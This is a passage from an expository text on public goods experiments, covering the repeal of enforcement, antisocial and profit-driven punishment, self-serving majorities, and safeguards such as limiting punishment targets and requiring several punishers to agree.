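Automatic removal of the scheme made groups richer, while groups that voted to end it probably ended up poorer. Three of the nine voting groups accounted for 15 of the 18 successes after repeal, and those three had never missed the target under the scheme. Guillen and colleagues found that groups with early failures did much worse after removal, and they attribute the voting groups' poor results to a higher number of such failures. With nine groups of each kind, it is hard to rule out that the vote itself did some harm. Members learned the result but not the margin,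 so they couldn't tell unanimous confidence from a 3–2 split. *Feeding the Leviathan*, an earlier version of the study, reports that groups cooperated as much after a vote as after automatic removal only when the vote clearly signalled trust.

Guillen and colleagues conclude that a good enforcer can teach people to cooperate without it. This is more plausible in their game than in the running example. In their game, if a member gives less when the group is exactly at the target, the group usually loses the good and that member ends up worse off. In the linear game a free rider always gains, and contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment fell as soon as punishment ended.

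### Members who stop taking part

An institution can also weaken without being repealed when members leave its upkeep to others, as happens with punishment funds and can happen with voting. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had 76 groups of five play 25 rounds online. Each person received 10 units a round and could contribute to a shared pool, which the experimenters doubled. In most groups, members voted every round on whether to share the pool among those who had given at least the group's average, those who had given at most the average, or everyone. Excluding low contributors works much like fining them. Members could abstain, and voting cost 0, 1 or 3 units.

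| | Average contribution | Abstentions | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no vote | 3.9 | – | 13.9 |
| Free vote | 7.0 | 2.4% | 17.0 |
| Vote costs 1 unit | 6.4 | 26.7% | 15.7 |
| Vote costs 3 units | 5.1 | 40.0% | 13.4 |

When voting was most expensive, people contributed more than they did without a vote but earned slightly less, because they spent more on voting than the extra contributions brought in. These earnings are calculated from the reported contributions and returns. Abstainers earned about 2.2 units more than voters in the same group and round. Abstention rose most after rounds in which it had been most profitable, as we would expect if people learn from their earnings. Contributions in these groups still did not collapse, and the people who kept voting did not turn against high contributors.

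### Punishing people who contribute

Some institutions deserve repeal. Peer punishment, for example, raises contributions only if people aim it at free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-player game of the running example, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A token spent on punishment took three from its target. Average contributions in six of the cities were:

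| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in all the cities punished free riders fairly similarly. The cities differed far more in antisocial punishment, which is the punishment of people who gave as much as the punisher or more. Contributions were lower where it was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90, and in some cities it was as heavy as the punishment of free riders. Antisocial punishment raises w towards q in the deterrence condition, (q − w)F > 12, and no affordable fine can then satisfy the condition.

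The correlation doesn't prove that antisocial punishment caused the low contributions. In cities where antisocial punishment later became common, students gave less even in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Low contributions and antisocial punishment may both reflect how far people trust strangers. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

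Revenge is one likely motive for punishing contributors. Students who had received more punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next, although they didn't know who had punished them. The review *Punishment* proposes competition as another motive, since anyone who spends 1 token to destroy 3 of someone else's gains 2 tokens relative to that person, whatever the target has done. Whatever the motive, voters in Muscat, Riyadh or Athens would have had good reason to abolish peer punishment, because it cost them tokens and didn't raise contributions.

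### Enforcing a wasteful rule

Accurately targeted punishment can also do harm if it enforces wasteful behaviour. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) removed the collective gain from the public goods game. Their 232 students in Melbourne played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four and could contribute up to 20 units a round. In one version the multiplier was 1, so contributions only redistributed money. In the other it was 0.8, so a fifth of every contribution was lost and the group earned the most if nobody contributed.

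| Multiplier | Average contribution, no punishment | Average contribution, punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

As in the ordinary game, high contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it. With a multiplier of 0.8, each player lost 10.8 units over the 20 rounds from the extra contributions alone. Punishment probably destroyed more than that, since each punishment point removed a total of 4 units from the group and groups gave an average of 39 points in the first 19 rounds, although half of them gave 12 or fewer.

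Revenge is an unlikely explanation, since players had new labels every round and few mentioned revenge afterwards. To test for a shared norm, Abbink and colleagues paid 115 other people to guess how most participants would rate each contribution in the wasteful game. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Among those who saw the record of a real group with punishment, people who saw more punishment rated giving nothing as more inappropriate, so punishment may help sustain a bad norm.

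These players had no vote. A vote could have helped, since they would all have benefited from ending the contributions, but voters who think that giving nothing is wrong might well have chosen to keep them. Niranjani and colleagues' language-model agents likewise kept following a contribution rule after it had become wasteful.

### Enforcers who profit from punishing

In the running example, an enforcer that keeps its fines earns nothing while everyone contributes. It earns more if members free ride, or if it can fine contributors too. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) tested what people do when they know that a punisher has a financial motive to punish. One player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared. Some punishers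 received a bonus for taking the money.

In a single round with 950 people, about 58% split the money when there was no punisher, 59% when there was an unpaid one and 49% when the punisher was paid. A second experiment, with 668 people over 12 rounds, recorded what the punishers did:

| | Punished a player who kept everything | Punished a player who split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid punishers | 51% | 8% |
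| Paid punishers | 72% | 23% |

Payment raised the gap between these two rates from 43 to 49 percentage points, so sharing became slightly more worthwhile. People nevertheless shared less, starting in the first round with a paid punisher, before they had seen any punishment. In a third experiment, the program punished every player who kept the money and no player who shared it. Sharing then rose over eight rounds under both kinds of punisher, but stayed lower throughout under paid ones.

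Alam and Rai conclude that paying punishers undermines what punishment normally conveys about how people ought to behave. When they described the game to other people, 72% thought its purpose was to maximise earnings if the punisher was paid, compared with 53% if the punisher was not. Their participants were all Americans recruited online. The game is about sharing, but they report the same basic effect in a public goods game.

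Reinforcement learners showed almost the opposite pattern. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents cooperated only when they were rewarded for punishing defectors. They had no views about a punisher's motives, and their reward depended on whom they punished, whereas Alam and Rai's punishers earned the bonus regardless of their target.

Many people also chose the harmful enforcer when they could. Of 399 people in the role of the second player, 42.5% picked a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose a paid punisher with the larger penalty could expect $4.73, compared with $5.84 without a punisher. People chose individually, but the paid punisher would have won if their choices had been counted as votes under plurality rule.

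### Majorities that vote for themselves

So far every member has had the same interest in a good rule, and the group went wrong through bad beliefs or bad enforcement. If members benefit unequally, a majority can understand a rule perfectly and still pass one that harms the group. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.30 to each of A, B and C but only 0.05 to D, or 0.95 in total. The rule makes all four contribute 20 tokens and pay the usual fee of 2:

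| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 20 | 22 |
| D | 20 | 2 |
| Group total | 80 | 68 |

The rule passes three to one, although it reduces the group's total by 12 tokens a round. D loses 18 tokens and the others gain 6 between them, so D could pay each of them 3 tokens to vote against the rule, and everyone would be better off than under it. Without such payments, the result depends only on how many members gain, regardless of how much each member gains or loses.

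Salahshour and colleagues' game gives low contributors a similar opportunity. If two people contribute 10 units each and three contribute nothing, the doubled pool holds 40 units. The three can vote to divide it among themselves and get 13.3 each, instead of the 8 they would get from equal shares. In the researchers' evolutionary model, a population could settle into rewarding low contributors or swing back and forth. But in the experiment, people with free voting mainly rewarded high contributors, who therefore had a reason to keep giving.

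Everyone in that experiment had the same endowment, so it is a better test of self-serving votes than of unequal interests. Cobo-Reyes and colleagues gave their two groups different incentives, but members who disliked their group's rule could leave. The danger of misuse is probably greater where members can't leave. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, a bare majority sometimes used its elected leader to exploit the rest.

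A majority can also tamper with the vote. In *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2018) ran online elections in which they asked people to pay for their vote to count, offered them money to vote differently, or excluded people with low incomes. Compliance with the elected rule fell strongly in each case, but only when the rule asked people to act for others' benefit. Enforcing a rule that wins such an election would have to rely more on fines.

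### Safeguards and their price

The best-tested safeguard is a limit on whom enforcers may punish. Alam and Rai told some participants that the punisher could take money only from players who had kept everything. This raised sharing whether or not the punisher was paid, and sharing was no longer lower under paid punishers. Voters seem to want this limit, since no group in Ertan, Page and Putterman's experiment voted to allow punishing high contributors. But the limit would not have helped Abbink and colleagues' players, who already punished mainly low contributors.

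Groups can also require several members to agree before anyone is fined. Suppose that each of an agent's three groupmates independently wants to punish a free rider half of the time and a contributor a tenth of the time:

| | One punisher is enough | Two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a free rider pays the fine | 87.5% | 50% |
| Chance that a contributor pays it | 27% | 2.8% |
| Fine needed to deter free riding | 20 tokens | 25.4 tokens |
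| A contributor's average loss at that fine | 5.4 tokens | 0.7 tokens |

A two-vote rule protects contributors well but requires a larger fine. This calculation fails if members share a grudge or a wasteful norm, because they then make the same mistakes.

Another safeguard is to pay the enforcer a flat wage, so that they have no stake in the fines. The Ugandan monitors raised contributions when paid this way, and the leaders in the Liberian experiment raised them only when paid this way.

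Voting thresholds are harder to get right. Unanimity would let D block the wasteful rule above, but it would also let a lone free rider block a good one. Requiring a supermajority for repeal would protect a working enforcer from overconfident voters, but it would protect an antisocial or profiteering enforcer equally. If each of five members independently favours repeal with probability 0.6, the group repeals the rule 68% of the time by simple majority, but only 34% of the time if repeal needs four votes. None of these experiments tested a supermajority for repeal.

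A trial suspension might avoid this choice. The group would stop paying its enforcer, but the enforcer would return automatically if average contributions fell below 17 tokens. If the members had learned to cooperate, they would save the fee permanently, and if not, they would lose little. Agents whose laws run as code, like those in Rehm's fishery, could write this condition into the law, so restoring the enforcer would not require a second vote after cooperation had started to fail.
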